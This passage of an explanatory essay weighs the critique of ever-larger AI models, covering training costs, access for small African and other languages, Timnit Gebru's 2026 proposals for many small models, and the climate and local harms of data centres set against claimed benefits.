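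Building a competitive model is cheaper than matching the largest training run. Mistral's trillion-parameter model cost perhaps $17 million to $29 million in chip time, which many governments and medium-sized companies could afford, but very few universities could. Public supercomputers have helped some groups, including the one that trained BLOOM. Strubell and colleagues had recommended shared public machines partly because owning hardware can be cheaper than renting it. The processors for their own project would have cost $145,000, about half the price of renting them on demand, and other projects could have used them afterwards.

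The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after working at Google and where she still works, is doing this on a small scale. She writes in *Frugal AI* (Gebru 2026) that a one-off investment of $400,000 would buy a cluster equivalent to almost $2 million a year of cloud services. (She doesn't say whether this includes electricity and staff.) The cluster would let DAIR and its partners train small models, but nothing close to the frontier. People's access to large models has therefore improved much more than their ability to make them, and those who only download a model have no say in what went into it.

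### Did larger models help smaller languages?

Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to bear the environmental harm from ever-larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Their question combines a claim about who suffers from climate change with one about who gets the technology. Access to the technology has changed a good deal since 2021.

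Large models had already proved useful for languages other than English. GShard, which Google described in 2020, translates 100 languages into English with a single mixture-of-experts network. On Google's own tests, it averaged 13.5 BLEU points more than separate models for each language. Languages with few training examples can benefit from what the network learns about the others. Training GShard took only 24 megawatt-hours. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the resulting carbon dioxide, divided among two billion people, is less per person than that from one text message. In 2022 Google Translate added Dhivehi and 23 other languages using a large multilingual model that had learned them without any translated examples.

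Small dedicated models also had early successes. Ogueji, Zhu and Lin (2021), in *Small Data? No Problem!*, trained AfriBERTa on less than a gigabyte of text in 11 African languages. In several of those languages, it was better at recognising names and sorting texts by topic than XLM-R, a general model trained on about 2,500 times as much text in 100 languages. In the same year, Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin reported that human judges preferred Lesan, their translation system for Amharic and Tigrinya, to Google's and Microsoft's. They were evaluating their own product, and the large systems have improved since.

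*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) compares small fine-tuned models with prompted general chat models across 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task. It found large gaps between English and the African languages on most tasks, and the gaps tended to be wider for languages with less available text. The fine-tuned models were still better at labelling names and parts of speech, though the chat models in that comparison are now old.

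Newer general models have narrowed the gap in at least some languages. On OpenAI's professionally translated version of MMLU, GPT-4o scored about 62% in Yoruba. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored about 81%, roughly ten points below its score in Spanish. But Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers and more digital text than most African languages. Exam questions also don't test whether a model can write natural Yoruba or understand a speaker on the phone.

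Waiting for the next large model has been a fairly good way to get better quality in languages with a reasonable amount of text. But someone still has to collect data for the smallest languages, and those who do it best may not want to hand it over. Gebru describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that gathers recordings to revive the language. When an American company asked to license its data, Te Hiku refused because its work has to serve Māori people first, an objection that a better general model wouldn't address.

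Gebru also argues that large models harm small developers even before the models work well. When Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a single model that translates between 200 languages, potential investors told small African companies to close, saying Facebook had solved the problem. Customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru heard similar complaints from several organisations but doesn't name the investors or count the cases. If she is right, a local product can lose funding because of a larger company's announcement, even if it still works better for its users.

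### How many useful problems need a large model?

Varoquaux and colleagues wrote the fullest recent statement of the case against scale. They accept that scale is sometimes useful, but dispute that it is the main cause of better performance or that every interesting problem needs it.

On several benchmarks, performance tends to level off as models get larger. A model of 0.7 gigabytes does well at finding objects in photographs, and 1 gigabyte is enough for outlining organs in medical scans. On tables of business data, methods based on decision trees beat neural networks and take much less time to train. Simple statistics did as well as deep learning at predicting how patients with epilepsy would fare. One robot that can serve dishes uses an image network with 11 million parameters. At Booking.com, better model performance eventually stopped producing more value.

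This is good evidence that many organisations use, or feel pressure to use, larger models than they need. It is weaker evidence about language models, which the scaling bet was mostly about. Their language plot levels off at about 21.5 gigabytes, or 11 billion parameters at two bytes each. But it compares downloadable models from different developers, so a poorly trained large model makes size itself look useless. Within one family, OLMo, the larger model had considerably more knowledge. Frontier models have also since solved problems that no model of that size has come close to solving.

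Their economic warning has also held up only in part. They cited an estimated loss of $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 as a sign that running costs threatened the business model. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. That revenue shows that many customers consider the models worth buying, but not that the companies are profitable or that the data centres will pay for themselves.

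Varoquaux and colleagues want researchers to report energy and memory use, compare large models with simple ones, and stop demanding ever-larger experiments from each other. Ravindran and colleagues turn this into a procedure for public projects in India. An agency would first decide what a system has to do, then ask whether it needs AI, and finally choose the smallest model that does the job with a safety margin. The procedure is sensible for a known task but less helpful for research, where nobody can predict how large a model a new ability will require.

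### What does Gebru want in 2026?

Gebru now objects less to the number of parameters than to the aim of building "one giant model for everything". In *Frugal AI*, she compares this aim to designing a vehicle for one passenger or a hundred that must also carry helicopters and travel by land and sea, whereas an engineer would ask what the vehicle is for. She doesn't want a cheaper ChatGPT either. DeepSeek's efficiency impressed her, but she was disappointed that the company had used it to make another large language model.

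Her main example is Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. In one case it turned a remark about a necklace into an account of a man killing people with a knife. She says older speech recognisers misheard words but didn't invent passages. Koenecke and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that about 1% of the transcripts they checked contained invented phrases, which is a serious problem in medical notes. But the largest Whisper model has only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the fault comes from a design that generates fluent text. The example therefore supports her case for specialised tools better than a case against size.

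As an alternative, Gebru proposes a federation of small language organisations that share data and offer customers a single point of access. DAIR calls the idea "Many models for many people". It might satisfy customers who want more languages, and it would leave each group in charge of its own data. In *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview (Satyanarayana, 2026), she says that she and her colleagues have tried to adopt some of Te Hiku's practices. The federation is still a proposal, so there are no results to compare with those of the large models.

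Gebru returned to the subject on 5 November 2026 in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). Duran, the host, introduces her as someone who thinks AI data centres "aren't really necessary". Gebru says that billionaires present AI as both a paradise and a mortal danger in order to keep control of it, and describes the latest warnings as "the same old, same old, basically, with more money".

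Whether the data centres are necessary depends on what people want to build. A federation of translation companies could manage with DAIR's cluster, but OpenAI couldn't train its next model on it. Gebru's argument is strongest as a defence of work neglected in the race to build general models. She goes too far when she says that industry has "absolutely no incentive" to use fewer resources. Companies that serve billions of prompts save a lot of money by making each one cheaper to process, as Google has done. She also complains that companies don't share their methods, which they have less reason to do.

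### Can the benefits pay for the harm?

Supporters of large models reply that an account of their costs should also include their benefits. Patterson and colleagues ended their discussion of emissions with examples of what language models were good for, and the examples are much stronger now. Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, and anyone can use the result for free. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. The patients were simulated, so the result shows what the system might contribute but doesn't measure how many people it has cured.

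A rough calculation suggests that the climate damage from training is small relative to what companies spend on it. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. At that rate, 15,000 tonnes from training GPT-4 would cause $2.9 million of damage, while Altman has said the model cost more than $100 million. The International Energy Agency attributes about 180 million tonnes a year to the electricity used by all data centres. That amounts to $34 billion of damage, less than a tenth of what four companies spent on capital projects in 2025. If the models are worth anything close to what companies spend on them, their benefits exceed the climate damage.

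A mathematical proof doesn't settle the critics' complaint that the people who benefit from scale aren't the ones it harms, because it doesn't compensate a family in the Maldives for a flooded house. The companies could afford to pay for the damage, but nobody makes them compensate the people who suffer it.

The same problem now exists much closer to the data centres. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026), a newsletter from 1 December, cites two lawsuits against Elon Musk's company xAI, one over gas turbines that it allegedly ran without permits and another over noise and vibration. Courts haven't decided either case. Anthropic has promised to cover increases in electricity prices caused by its data centres, but is also reportedly spending $3.4 billion on gas generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts. If they ran continuously for a year, they would produce enough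 electricity to train GPT-3 more than 11,000 times. Lorica argues that a promise about electricity bills does nothing for neighbours who live with the noise and exhaust.
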